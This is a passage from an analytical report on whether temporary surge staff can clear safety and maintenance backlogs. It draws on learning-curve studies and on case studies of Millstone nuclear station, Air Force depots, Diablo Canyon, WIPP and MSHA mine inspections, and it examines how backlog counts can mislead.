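If Benkard's figures held for the plant whose permanent inspectors normally close 90 items a month, those inspectors would be able to close about 66 a month after a year of only supervising while contractors did all the inspecting. They would relearn slowly, because working more slowly also gives them less practice. After a year back on inspections, they would be closing about 70 a month.

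If the permanent inspectors instead keep inspecting during the surge, and supervision only cuts their output from 90 a month to 81, they retain 96% of their usual experience and can close about 88 a month when the contractors leave. Less practice alone would therefore not reduce the output of a team that keeps inspecting from 90 to 80. Experienced people would have to leave, or juniors would have to go untrained, for output to fall that far.

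Inspectors probably lose skill more slowly than these aircraft factory figures suggest. Work on a single aircraft assembly could last four weeks, so Lockheed's workers repeated some tasks only rarely. Someone who tests pressure valves every day has less chance to forget how. The annual inspection of an unusual vessel is more like Lockheed's work. Managers are also most tempted to give that job to a specialist contractor, and after two or three years the plant may have nobody left who has done it.

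Benkard's model implies that, with a single type of plane, doubling the production rate and finishing in half the time would have cut the average labour per plane by 13%, from about 374,000 hours to 325,000, because less experience would have faded between planes. By the same logic, a crew of contractors that works intensively for six months should do better than one that comes for a few weeks every quarter.

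### Skills that fade and people who leave

The distinction between staff getting out of practice and staff leaving matters to anyone planning a surge, because refresher training helps with the first problem but does not replace the knowledge lost when people move to another employer.

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet used data on ambulance companies and their workforce to separate the effects of turnover and skill decay. Both contributed to forgetting, but turnover had twice the effect of skill decay among those who stayed.

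If safety inspection is similar, keeping a few of the surge staff is worth more than retraining the permanent ones. But ambulance work depends heavily on knowledge that crews haven't written down, and a plant that keeps good inspection records might lose less when someone leaves. Argote and her colleagues had looked for the same effect in the shipyards and found that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity. Shipbuilding jobs may have been easy to hand over, or the measure may have been too crude, since a count of hires and dismissals treats the loss of a foreman the same as the loss of a labourer.

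Laboratory experiments can isolate rustiness from turnover, because nobody joins or leaves. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid subjects spent between four and eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus. They came back at an assigned time, up to 114 days later, and did the task again for about four hours. The study measured forgetting by how much longer their first four attempts after returning took than their learning curves predicted. Thirty-one of the 35 subjects produced usable data.

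How much people had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. Learning speed made no difference to forgetting, so a manager can't assume that the quickest recruits will keep their skills longest. The experiment was small, and its subjects had practised for a day at most. Its results are a fair guide for a contractor who learned the plant's permit system in a morning and returns four months later, but a poor one for an inspector with twenty years in the job.

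### Temporary staff and the jobs they get

All of this evidence concerns how fast people work or how much they get done. At Calship, speed improved while safety got worse, and a count of finished ships would have shown only the improvement. A count of closed inspections likewise doesn't show whether safety has declined.

Comparing the accident rates of temporary and permanent workers can be very misleading, because managers don't assign work at random. They often bring in contractors for jobs that are dangerous whoever does them.

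At a hypothetical refinery, routine work causes two injuries per million hours and work during a maintenance shutdown causes eight, for permanent and temporary staff alike. Permanent staff spend 900,000 hours on routine work and 100,000 on the shutdown. Temporary staff spend 200,000 hours on routine work and 800,000 on the shutdown.

| | Expected injuries on routine work | Expected injuries on the shutdown | Injuries per million hours |
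|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Contractors | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The contractors' injury rate is more than two and a half times as high as the permanent staff's, although the two groups are equally safe at every job. A fair comparison would compare the two groups on shutdown work alone. Conversely, if the refinery counts only its employees' injuries, it can lower its recorded rate from 2.6 to 2 by giving contractors all the shutdown work, without making anybody safer.

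Studies of hospitals have a similar problem. A ward calls in agency nurses when its regular nurses are ill or it has too many patients, and either could harm patients whatever the agency nurses do. An analyst therefore needs to know the total number of nurses on duty and how sick the patients were, as well as how many of the nurses were temporary.

Adjusting for conditions does not show who, if anyone, would have done the work instead of a temporary worker. An agency nurse may do worse than a regular nurse but still be much better than no nurse. When there is a backlog, the alternative to a contractor's inspection is often no inspection for another year. A contractor who finds six in ten faults therefore makes the plant safer, provided that everyone remembers the other four may still be there. The inspection does harm if the plant records the vessel as inspected and postpones the next visit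 by five years, because people would at least have known that an overdue vessel had not been checked.

### When a newcomer finds more

Experience should help inspectors find faults, but the number of faults they report is a poor test of whether it does. If managers send their most experienced inspectors to the worst equipment, those inspectors will report more faults even if they are no better at finding them. When the same inspector reports fewer faults on each visit to a site, the site may have improved, or the inspector may have stopped noticing things.

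That last possibility is an argument for bringing in new inspectors. Suppose a vessel has 100 faults, and an inspector who has known it for years finds 80 of them, while a newcomer working alone would find 60. If the experienced inspector returns with the same blind spots, they will find nothing new. A newcomer who is no more likely to miss the remaining 20 faults than any others would find 12 of them, and so would be more useful on the second visit despite being the weaker inspector.

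The advantage depends on the two inspectors missing different things. Neither will see a crack hidden behind insulation. A newcomer who has to rely on the experienced inspector's notes may also check only the places recorded in them.

A plant can use the overlap between two independent inspections to estimate how many faults both inspectors missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate is

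*total faults = faults found by the first × faults found by the second ÷ faults found by both*

In the example, the experienced inspector finds 80 faults and the newcomer finds 60, including 48 (60%) of the experienced inspector's 80. The estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48, or 100, although the two inspectors have found only 92 between them. The estimate is too low when both inspectors tend to miss the same faults. If everything on the newcomer's list were also on the experienced inspector's, the formula would give 80, as if no faults had been missed.

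This kind of check is easy during a surge because the plant has contractors on site who have never seen its equipment. They could reinspect a random sample of recent work without seeing the earlier reports. Reinspecting a handful of vessels would not give a precise estimate, but it might show the permanent inspectors what they had stopped noticing, and they would keep that knowledge after the contractors left.

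### From a surge to a weaker core

The evidence is strongest for the claim that organisations can lose know-how when people leave or go without practice, although the size of the loss is disputed. This evidence gives managers reason to keep some surge staff and to make sure permanent inspectors continue to inspect.

There is much less evidence that a surge weakens the permanent staff. None of these studies measured what permanent staff could do at an organisation with overdue safety work, both before temporary workers arrived and after they left. Production records also don't show whether experienced staff resigned because they were tired of supervising, or whether junior staff missed their training. Even if Benkard's figure of 4% a month is correct, it does not show how often a surge causes either problem.

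## Maintenance backlogs before, during and after extra crews

Maintenance records list overdue work directly, unlike production records. A detailed set comes from Millstone, a nuclear power station in Connecticut. Its three reactors shut down between November 1995 and March 1996, and from June 1996 none could restart without permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator hired outside engineers and spent more than two years preparing Unit 3 to run and more than three years preparing Unit 2. It closed Unit 1 permanently. The operator then had to report to the NRC every quarter on the work it had put off.

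The list of postponed work dates from June 1998, when Unit 3 restarted and much of the recovery was already over. In *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, Callan (1998) reported the operator's estimate that it had already completed about 60% of the items identified since the shutdown began. The operator's figures show how quickly new work arrived, and how quickly staff closed it, in the year after the main effort ended. They count jobs rather than workers, so they don't show how many contractors worked at Unit 3, when they left or which jobs they did.

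### What Millstone left until after the restart

Callan, then the NRC's most senior staff official, said the operator required a job to be finished before the restart if it supported a change to the plant's operating limits, corrected a departure from the licensed design, met a commitment to the NRC, or settled a doubt about whether an important safety system would work. Other jobs could wait if managers agreed. The main effort therefore ended when the reactor was fit to run, with thousands of jobs still on the list.

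This is a kind of exit criterion, and it depends on staff sorting the jobs correctly. NRC inspectors read a one-line description of every postponed job. In April 1998 they also checked a random sample of 200 from about 9,600 open requests for action and found none that staff had wrongly postponed. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 140 requests. The operator's own risk analysts concluded that the postponed work had no measurable effect on the likelihood of reactor core damage, but they identified nine engineering changes relevant to that risk and recommended giving them high priority.

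Clearing one backlog also took time from other safety work. At Millstone, a small group of engineers who reviewed the plant's safety independently of its managers cut their backlog of unreviewed reports on operating experience from several hundred to about 40. But they completed only 12 independent reviews in 1997, down from 24 the year before, and Callan attributed the drop to the effort spent on the backlog. The size of the backlog alone would not have shown that decline.

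### The year after the restart

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, the operator, reported in its *Second Quarter Backlog Performance Report for 1999* (1999) that Unit 3 had 7,097 postponed items when it restarted and 2,598 a year later, a fall of 63%. The company had frozen this list at the restart and recorded most new work separately, so the list was almost certain to shrink. Including the new work changes the result.

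| Unit 3 | Open at restart, June 1998 | Of those, still open in June 1999 | All open items, June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action assignments | 3,915 | 1,320 | 3,139 |
| Engineering jobs | 777 | 405 | 538 |
| Repair orders | 583 | 135 | 351 |
| Assessments of degraded equipment | 28 | 10 | 21 |
| Temporary modifications | 15 | 9 | 16 |

Corrective action assignments, which are tasks to fix problems reported by staff, made up more than half of the frozen list. The number of those on the list fell by two-thirds over the year, but the total including new assignments fell by only a fifth. The repair backlog fell by 40%, even counting new orders. The last column slightly overstates the improvement because it leaves out new repairs waiting for a future shutdown, and its engineering total excludes new evaluations of a minor type that made up 75 of the original items.

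According to the company's running totals, about 4,630 new corrective action assignments arrived over the year and staff closed about 5,410. The closures include both old and new assignments, as well as any that managers cancelled.

| Period | New assignments a month | Closed a month | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 to January 1999 | 443 | 522 | 3,361 |
| February to mid-May 1999 | 238 | 349 | 2,973 |
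| Mid-May to end of June 1999 | 467 | 357 | 3,139 |

Closures fell by a third after January. Nearly all of the fall was in old items, where closures dropped from 278 a month to 133, while staff dealt with new items almost as fast as before. Contractors leaving around the turn of the year could explain this pattern, but so could staff doing the easy jobs first or managers cancelling the least important ones early on.

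Travers (1999), in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2*, gave another reason. Travers, who had succeeded Callan at the NRC, reported in April 1999 that Millstone's engineers were busy with a growing stream of new work, preparations to refuel Unit 3 and getting Unit 2 ready to restart. He said progress on Unit 3's postponed work was limited. If he was right, the recovery of Unit 2 helped delay that work.

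Unit 3 was refuelled in May and June. The backlog had been shrinking steadily until mid-May, but it rose by 166 assignments over the next six weeks. Staff were still closing about 350 assignments a month, as they had in the spring, but new ones were arriving almost twice as fast. A plant with such a cycle needs to compare its backlog at the same point in successive cycles to avoid mistaking a seasonal rise in work for a decline in staff capacity.

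Unit 2 restarted in May 1999 with 4,596 postponed items. Seven weeks later, staff had cut that fixed list by 12%, but total corrective action assignments had risen from 2,620 to 2,671 and defects on the control room panels from 24 to 29. Seven weeks is too short to tell whether the staff could keep up.

### Signs of a trap, and what else changed

The tipping-point model of a safety backlog assumes that overdue jobs create further jobs, and Travers found that they did at Millstone. In the nine months after its restart, Unit 3 shut down from full power four times because of faults or disturbances, and some of the postponed work had contributed to the unit's troubles. These events and the effects of the postponed jobs added to the urgent work. Travers didn't estimate how many new jobs each overdue one produced, so nobody can calculate a tipping point for Millstone from his account.

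He also found that staff had not thoroughly engineered several modifications they made late in the long shutdown, during final testing, and that in one case this damaged equipment. A count of completed jobs on the day of the restart would have included those modifications. Work rushed at the end of a surge may need repairs after the extra workers have gone.

The operator had planned to assess early in 1999 how well it was reducing Unit 3's backlog, but postponed the assessment until the third quarter because it clashed with preparations for refuelling. In this small example, urgent work displaced an activity that might have reduced such work, though a six-month delay does not prove that the plant was in a capability trap.

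So much else changed at Millstone that no one could isolate the effect of extra workers. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the parent company recruited Bruce Kenyon from another utility in 1996 to run its nuclear business. The operator also replaced other managers, introduced a new system for planning jobs, and set up a programme to protect employees who raised safety concerns. In 1997 it lowered the threshold for reporting a problem, which by itself would have increased the number of new corrective action assignments even if nothing on site had got worse. A comparison with the years before the shutdown would therefore be misleading even if the counts existed.

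### Outside engineers who lengthened the list

The best-documented contractors at Millstone were hired to find faults, after the NRC ordered the operator to have an independent firm check whether each reactor matched its design and licence. At Unit 2 the firm was Parsons Power Group, which spent about 223,500 engineering hours on the work, according to Travers. That is equivalent to more than a hundred engineers working full time for a year.

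Parsons examined 11 of the plant's 63 main safety systems in depth and checked selected features of many others. By the end of its search in December 1998, it had confirmed 75 departures from the design or licence and 521 minor errors, such as mistakes in drawings. None would have stopped a safety system from working. When Unit 2 restarted, corrective work from this review accounted for 638 of the 4,596 postponed items, or about 14%.

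The contractors turned errors that already existed at Unit 2 into work that someone could plan, but a review that looked only at the length of the list would have counted this as harm. Parsons found problems that the operator's own earlier check had missed or hadn't yet reached. About 20 of the 75 departures were in areas that the operator had already marked as troublesome and was still examining.

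To keep Parsons's reviewers independent, the rules limited their direct contact with the plant's engineers and required most communication to be in writing. Travers called the exchange of technical information "time consuming and inefficient", because Parsons often had to write again or ask for a conference call before the operator understood a question. These exchanges took time that the plant's engineers could have spent on repairs.

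Outsiders also need to be able to report what they find. In August 1997, two contract workers in Millstone's valve department lost their jobs, and two separate investigations concluded that this was retaliation for legally protected activity. The operator took steps to reverse the dismissals, and the NRC later proposed an $88,000 fine. Temporary workers are easier to dismiss than permanent ones, so a plant that relies on them to notice faults has to protect them at least as well as its own employees.

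### A list that reached zero

One part of Millstone's backlog was nearly eliminated and did not return during the period the records cover. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2001), which Connecticut's legislature set up to oversee the state's nuclear plants, tracked the least serious discrepancies from the independent reviews. At Unit 3, they fell from 838 at the restart to zero by the end of December 2000, two and a half years later. At Unit 2, they fell from 638 to 38 in about twenty months, and managers promised to deal with the rest within another year.

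The outside engineers stopped adding discrepancies to this list once they had finished their review, and the few later additions came from staff who split existing problems into separate tasks. Any team that keeps closing items will eventually empty such a list, and it can't fill up again. The result shows that Millstone's staff finished a large one-off job, but not that they could keep up with the several hundred corrective action assignments that arrived each month.

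The operator had also promised the NRC that it would resolve Unit 3's discrepancies by March 2000, while it gave itself until June 2002 for other postponed work. The firmer date may have helped, although nobody tested that. It may also have led staff to correct drawings while more important jobs waited, since these discrepancies were by definition minor.

Other signs from 2000 suggest that the permanent staff had not become weaker. The council reported that Unit 3 had no unplanned automatic shutdowns that year and that Unit 2 completed its refuelling in under 41 days. One operator told the council's observer that "we couldn't have done this two years ago". In May the NRC returned both reactors to routine oversight. But that autumn the company running the plant broke the NRC's rules by taking from 23 August to 20 September to correct a significant fault affecting an emergency water pump at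 Unit 2. After inspections ending in early 2001, the NRC (2001) judged that the plant generally ran its corrective action programme adequately, but noted multiple findings over the previous year. Better management could explain the improvement as easily as extra staff could.

Hospital waiting lists are a useful contrast because a shorter wait may encourage more patients to join. Suppose 1,200 people are waiting for an operation, and each month the hospital adds 100 people to the list and treats 100. A one-off grant pays for 600 extra operations, which halves the list. If doctors then refer one more patient each month for every 25 by which the list falls short of 1,200, the list regains half of the 600 in about 17 months and more than 90% within five years. The extra patients still get their operations, but the wait returns to what it was. Clearing overdue maintenance can instead reduce new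 work, since a plant with fewer neglected pumps should have fewer breakdowns. The same surge may therefore affect a waiting list and a maintenance backlog differently, and a manager would need to check whether this holds at the plant before applying lessons from hospitals.

### Clearing a backlog on paper

Completing a job removes it from the list of overdue work, but so does cancelling it, extending its deadline, moving it to another list or deciding that it no longer counts. Millstone's records include examples of all of these, so they are a good guide to what a reviewer should look for.

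The operator promised to "disposition" its postponed work. Callan explained that this meant completing each job, scheduling it, or eliminating it with a justification. He thought many of the less important items would probably be eliminated, and noted that the operator had not yet written its criteria for eliminating them.

A target for dispositioning overdue inspections can hide how many have been completed, because cancelled and rescheduled inspections also count. Suppose a plant has 500 overdue inspections. Contractors complete 200, managers cancel 100 as unnecessary, and planners reschedule 150 for next year. The plant has dispositioned 90% of the inspections, but only 40% are complete. If the surge ends then, the 150 rescheduled inspections will fall due after the contractors have left, and the permanent staff will seem to have let the backlog return.

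Millstone's operator moved its deadlines for postponed work more than once. In March 1998, it planned to deal with all of Unit 3's postponed work before restarting the unit from its next refuelling, which it expected in the second quarter of 1999. In June 1998, it allowed itself another six months for most of the work. By mid-1999 the deadline was June 2002, which the company had chosen to fit its schedule of engineering work. It also moved Unit 2's deadline to the end of 2001, explaining that this would let staff concentrate on running both reactors safely instead of on items with no safety significance. Both changes may well have been right, but a count of overdue jobs in 2000 would leave out any job due in 2002, however long it had been waiting.

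A change of definition can shorten a list of faults, as the count of "operator work-arounds" shows. A work-around is a fault that forces control room staff to operate equipment in a way its designers didn't intend, and enough of them can distract staff in an emergency. Unit 3 had 21 on 23 June 1999 and 5 a week later. Staff may have fixed some during the refuelling, but the only explanation Northeast Nuclear Energy Company gave was that it had screened the list against a revised procedure, which brought Unit 3 into line with Unit 2. The company's target was no more than ten, and its summary counted 11 of the original 15 work-arounds as completed.

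Staff stopped writing "non-conformance reports" and recorded new problems of that type as condition reports, which added to the corrective action total. The old category could then only shrink, even if the plant was making as many mistakes as before.

None of this shows that the operator was cheating, because a low threshold for reporting problems produces many trivial reports, and engineers who work through all of them have less time for serious faults. The plant's internal oversight team reviewed how managers ranked and cancelled jobs and agreed with every cancellation it observed. But cancelling a job means accepting a risk, so backlog figures should list cancelled and completed jobs in separate columns to let readers see what the extra crews achieved.

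Having outsiders check the work itself is a stronger safeguard. The NRC (2004) reports that eleven inspectors and contractors spent ten months, including five weeks on site, evaluating the corrective action programme at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, before it restarted in 2004. Few organisations could do that for every backlog, but checking even a small sample of closed and cancelled jobs would catch the worst abuses.

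Reported performance at the US Air Force's three aircraft overhaul depots can differ greatly from actual performance because managers can move deadlines. Each aircraft arrives with a target completion date. If mechanics find unplanned corrosion or cracks, the depot can ask for a later date, and it can make this request up to 15 days after finishing the work. For example, if an overhaul with a target of 200 days takes 260, and the depot then obtains a revised target of 260 days, the aircraft is recorded as on time.

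GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026), by the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, measured the effect of revising targets. The Air Force had changed the target to match the actual time taken for 49% of the aircraft delayed between 2020 and 2024. The figure was 89% at the Oklahoma City depot, and 34% and 25% at the other two. In 2024, 73% of aircraft were late by the original targets, but by the revised targets more than half were on time and performance had improved since the previous year.

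Air Force officials defended the revised targets because they thought depots shouldn't be penalised for problems outside their control. That is fair as far as blame goes, but a squadron is without its aircraft for just as long whoever is at fault. GAO recommended using the original target as a main measure of timeliness and reporting separately how much of the delay the depots could not control. The same arrangement would work for a safety backlog if each item permanently kept its original due date and managers could record a new date and their reasons beside it.

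Even an accurate count of late items doesn't show how late they are. Between 2020 and 2024, 46% of the Air Force's KC-46 tankers were late, by a median of 8 days, while 83% of its C-5 transports were late, by a median of 376 days. If managers sent extra workers to the aircraft that were nearly ready, a surge could greatly reduce the percentage that were late while barely changing the median delay.

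### Work dropped because a site was due to close

Managers can also create a backlog by dropping work as unnecessary and later finding that they need it. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, was due to close in 2025. NBC Bay Area reported that regulators had agreed with the owner, PG&E, that it could skip some scheduled inspections and recommended upgrades before then. When the state let the plant stay open longer, backed by $1.4 billion in loans, the work became necessary again.

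The work included checking the cooling system for corrosion and testing whether years of radiation had made the reactor vessels' steel brittle. A pipe in the emergency cooling system had already failed in 2020 because of corrosion that staff had missed. An alarm system from 1968 relied on a dwindling stock of spare parts that officials did not expect to last beyond the original closing date. Richard McWhorter, a former regulator who advises the plant's independent safety panel, warned before the reprieve that staff would suddenly face many more inspections and that nobody should underestimate the amount of work.

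A change of plan at Diablo Canyon brought back work that had been off the list for years. No temporary workers had left, and the permanent staff had not lost any skill. At a plant that had recently finished a surge, the same sudden rise in overdue work would look like decay. Each inspection's original due date would distinguish the two causes, provided that someone had kept it after the cancellation.

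The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the US government buries waste from nuclear weapons work, has had the same problem over a longer period. The Department of Energy expected the site to stop taking waste by 2023, so it did little extra maintenance on the buildings and equipment there. By 2024 the site was only 44% full, and the department now expects to use it until the 2080s. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2025) reports that a 2016 survey identified more than $37 million of deferred maintenance, over two and a half times what the department estimated it would spend on all maintenance and repairs at the site in 2025.

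The site's managers have since replaced or refurbished some equipment, but 29 of the site's 56 essential assets were still in substandard or inadequate condition in 2023. The hoist that lifts mined salt to the surface dates from 1924. Private contractors run the whole site under long contracts and do its daily maintenance, so they are in effect its permanent staff. The contractor that took over after winning the contract in 2022 inherited maintenance cost records in which many of the entries of zero were probably wrong. GAO judged the records too unreliable to show any trend in spending.

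A surge could clear much of the backlog at either site, since a long-postponed inspection or work on a worn-out substation is a one-off job for a specialist crew. It is less clear whether the permanent staff could keep up afterwards. The routine work that managers had dropped would resume on equipment older than planned, and a staff sized for a plant in its last years might be too small to do it.

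The Air Force's three depots have faced growing work of this kind even though each has filled at least 90% of its positions since 2020. The share of aircraft that were late by their original targets rose from 31% in 2019 to 73% in 2024. Officials told GAO that unplanned work was becoming more common as the aircraft aged. The depots were also short of particular workers, including engineers and mechanics, and officials said the main difficulty in hiring and keeping them was competing with private-sector pay. A temporary crew would relieve the depots only if it included such workers, and the depots would have to compete with the same private employers to recruit them.

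## Safety inspectorates that hired in a hurry

A government safety agency often has to train its own inspectors, whereas a plant can hire trained ones from a contracting firm. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) does not let new inspectors work alone until they have completed formal training and the Secretary of Labor has authorized them. Emergency funding can therefore take years to produce extra inspections, and in the meantime existing staff have to train the newcomers.

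### The mine inspectors hired after 2006

The law requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2006, the number of its coal inspectors fell from 605 to 496, while the number of major coal-cutting machines in use, a rough measure of how much mining there is to inspect, rose by 9%. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007) attributes much of the decline to labour costs, which rose by 7.7% over those years while funding rose by less than 1%, so the agency could not afford to replace people who left.

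In fiscal 2006, MSHA missed 147 required inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines. District 4, which covered southern West Virginia and had the fewest inspectors relative to the amount of mining, accounted for 125 of them. The shortage worsened when MSHA took inspectors off routine work to investigate that year's fatal accidents at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines.

Congress responded with emergency money for hiring. By September 2007, MSHA had hired 273 people in just over a year and had 257 trainees, none of whom could yet inspect a mine alone. To fill the gap, it sent experienced inspectors to understaffed districts for two weeks at a time and paid for overtime.

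The workforce stayed larger even though the extra money was a one-off. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Internal Review of MSHA's Actions at the Upper Big Branch Mine-South* (2012), the agency had 584 coal enforcement staff at the end of fiscal 2005 and 748 in March 2010, with only 12 posts vacant. The agency had therefore expanded its permanent staff, so this case shows what happens when an agency keeps the people it hires in a hurry.

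Trainees needed about two years to become fully qualified inspectors. They took 21 weeks of classes, split into six modules, and worked in the field under an experienced inspector between modules. After the fourth module, they could apply for authority to inspect alone.

| Fiscal year | Staff authorised to inspect alone | Trainees | Average years of experience since authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
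| 2005 | 85 | 17 | 12.3 |
| 2006 | 89 | 23 | 10.4 |
| 2007 | 88 | 44 | 8.4 |
| 2008 | 112 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 114 | 25 | 5.6 |
| 2010 (to March) | 127 | 12 | 5.2 |

In 2007 the district had nearly twice as many trainees as the year before and one fewer authorised inspector. By 2010 it had 50% more authorised inspectors than in 2005, but their average experience had fallen by more than half.

Many experienced inspectors must have left, because newcomers alone can't account for the low average. If all 85 of the 2005 inspectors had stayed and the 42 extra ones had had no experience, the average would have been about eight years, but it was 5.2. The district's total experience (the number of inspectors multiplied by their average experience) fell by more than a third while its headcount grew.

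According to the review, many experienced inspectors left before 2006, when MSHA could not replace them. They seem to have kept leaving after the hiring began, since the steepest fall in the table came between 2007 and 2008. The figures are weak evidence that the hiring drove anyone out, because they don't show whether these people retired, were promoted, or were tired of supervising trainees. However, they show that an agency can recruit successfully and still have less experience to draw on four years later.

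### Who trained the newcomers

By the time the money came, District 4 had so few experienced inspectors that recent recruits had to train newer ones. In March 2010, for example, an inspector took a trainee to watch a demonstration of coal-cutting equipment. The inspector had been authorized to work alone for about five months and had not finished the entry-level course.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) expected experienced inspectors to attend two weeks of retraining every two years. *Journeyman Mine Inspectors Do Not Receive Required Periodic Retraining* (2010), a report by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that 56% of a sample of 102 inspectors had not done so in the 2006–2007 cycle. During fiscal 2007 and 2008, MSHA increased its number of inspectors by 26% and gave initial training to more than 350 recruits.

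Reviewers from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) looked at nine District 4 inspectors who were due for retraining. None had attended in the two years before April 2010, and five had not attended for more than four years. MSHA cancelled scheduled retraining sessions five times in 2008 and 2009 because too few people enrolled from any district. Part of the course covered mistakes inspectors had made before the 2006 disasters, and the reviewers found some of those mistakes recurring in District 4.

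District staff said they could not attend training and still complete the inspections required by law. This is close to the first step of Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, in which urgent work crowds out training. In the full cycle, missed training then leads to more urgent work. Nobody showed that this happened, and inspections fall due every quarter regardless of how well an agency does them.

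Specialists also lost time to routine inspections. In 2004, District 4's manager moved some technical specialists into the general inspection teams, and the district kept using specialists for routine work after the hiring. As a result, a backlog of mine ventilation plans built up. The electrical department's supervisor estimated that mines had put as many as 25 new high-voltage substations into service without an inspection by an electrical specialist. A completion rate for routine inspections would not have shown either problem.

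MSHA later tried to make training as binding as inspections. Under a policy issued in January 2011, inspectors who miss their continuing education lose their inspection duties unless they obtain an extension. A district manager who postpones training to keep up with inspections therefore risks having fewer people available to inspect.

### The Upper Big Branch explosion

On 5 April 2010, methane ignited at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in District 4 and set off a coal dust explosion that killed 29 miners. MSHA's accident investigators blamed the mine's operator and its parent company, Massey Energy, for violating basic safety standards. An internal review then examined the work of MSHA's inspectors over the 18 months before the explosion.

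MSHA inspectors had carried out the six regular inspections the law required in that time. All but one of the lead inspectors had joined MSHA since the 2006 disasters and had been there for 13 to 52 months. The inspectors left parts of the mine unexamined during each inspection. Staff also inspected one passage four times without noticing that the operator had not installed the extra roof supports it had agreed to, and they followed outdated instructions for sampling coal dust.

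Yet these inspectors and their colleagues cited 684 violations at the mine in 18 months, and in fiscal 2009 the mine received more citations and orders of one serious type than any other in the country. The inspectors would have looked like some of MSHA's best if judged by the number of violations they reported.

The internal review found no evidence that District 4's staff had caused the explosion. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of an Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), a panel of four experts appointed by the head of the government's occupational safety research institute accepted this finding but concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The operator had warned its foremen when inspectors arrived, but it could not have hidden the missing roof supports or the coal dust throughout the mine.

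It is harder to say how much of this was due to inexperience. The panel read transcripts of 28 of the internal review team's 88 interviews with MSHA staff. It found many instances where staff did not understand the agency's policies and procedures, as one would expect of people trained in a hurry. But the panel also pointed out that inspectors may know a rule and fail to act on it for institutional or psychological reasons.

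The panel found very similar lapses in MSHA's reviews of five earlier disasters, according to WGBH's *Report Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012). One was the 2001 explosions at the Jim Walter mine in Alabama, five years before the emergency hiring. By then, the number of inspectors relative to mining had been rising for several years, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported in 2007. If inspectors made similar mistakes when the agency was better staffed, inexperience can't be the only cause.

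There is better evidence that the agency lost knowledge about this particular mine through turnover. In 2004, MSHA's engineers investigated a flood of methane through cracks in the mine's floor and recommended ways to guard against another. District 4 never had the operator add these to its ventilation plan. The internal review attributes this to the rapid turnover of temporary district managers between June 2003 and July 2004. The acting manager and the ventilation supervisor who knew about the methane then changed jobs, and nobody had put the engineers' reports in the files that later staff used to review the operator's plans. When the operator submitted a new plan in 2009, the reviewers did not know about the risk. Putting the reports in those files would have preserved the warning despite the turnover.

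### One year's money for contested citations

MSHA had a second backlog, of legal disputes. Mine operators can contest its citations before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, and a pending case delays the penalty. Operators contested about 7% of citations in 2006 and more than 25% in 2009, according to the record of a 2010 Senate Appropriations Committee hearing. In July 2010, Congress gave the Department of Labor and the commission $22 million to spend within a year, mainly on reducing the backlog.

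For the surge, the department planned to hire about 78 lawyers and support staff on temporary or fixed-term contracts and leave the most complex cases to its permanent lawyers. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission chose not to use its share of the money to hire permanent judges, and took on temporary law clerks and contract legal assistants instead.

The *Case Backlog Reduction Project Joint Operating Plan* (2010), by the Department of Labor and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, gives an unusually clear estimate of how much work is lost while new staff are hired and trained. The department's extra staff could have handled about 26,000 citations in a year if they had been fully trained from the first day. The department expected 18,000 to 22,000, or 15 to 31% fewer, after allowing for recruitment, training and setting up offices. Even 22,000 would have left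 most of the 63,000 citations in the targeted backlog. The agencies estimated that clearing it would take 2.9 to 3.5 years, assuming Congress provided more money for the following two years.

MSHA's inspectors had to help the lawyers prepare cases and appear as witnesses. According to the plan, the agency couldn't use new recruits to relieve them because training a replacement would have taken two years and the money lasted only one. It paid its inspectors overtime instead.

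The "targeted backlog" was a fixed list of cases that operators had contested between October 2007 and February 2010. As at Millstone, the list shrank while new work arrived that was not on it. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission and Department of Labor's *Third Quarterly Progress Report* (2011) gives counts for both the list and the new work.

| Date | Targeted cases | Other pending cases | All pending cases |
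|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2010 | 10,424 | 7,167 | 17,591 |
| 28 October 2010 | 8,523 | 10,063 | 18,586 |
| 28 January 2011 | 7,317 | 11,818 | 19,135 |
| 28 April 2011 | 5,468 | 13,228 | 18,696 |

In nine months the targeted backlog fell by almost half, but the total backlog rose by 6% because operators and others filed 8,378 new cases while the commission disposed of 7,275. The commission closed more cases than it received only in the third quarter, when it disposed of 3,032 and received about 2,600. Claims Journal (2011) reported that by the end of July 2011 the total had fallen to 17,100, about 500 fewer than a year earlier, and two-thirds of the targeted cases had been resolved.

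The surge therefore kept the total roughly level despite a flood of new cases, which was more than its planners had promised. The agencies disposed of 27,092 targeted citations in nine months, while the department had expected at most 22,000 in a year. The temporary staff weren't responsible for all of this, since the count included complex cases handled by permanent lawyers. The commission had also simplified its procedures for some cases and changed its rules on settlements. Lawyers also settled cases in bulk, including about 163 in a single agreement with one coal company.

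Those procedural changes and some of what the temporary lawyers learned could outlast the jobs paid for with the emergency money. In one case, the lawyers suggested clarifying a passage in an MSHA handbook to help operators comply with the rules, which might prevent later disputes.

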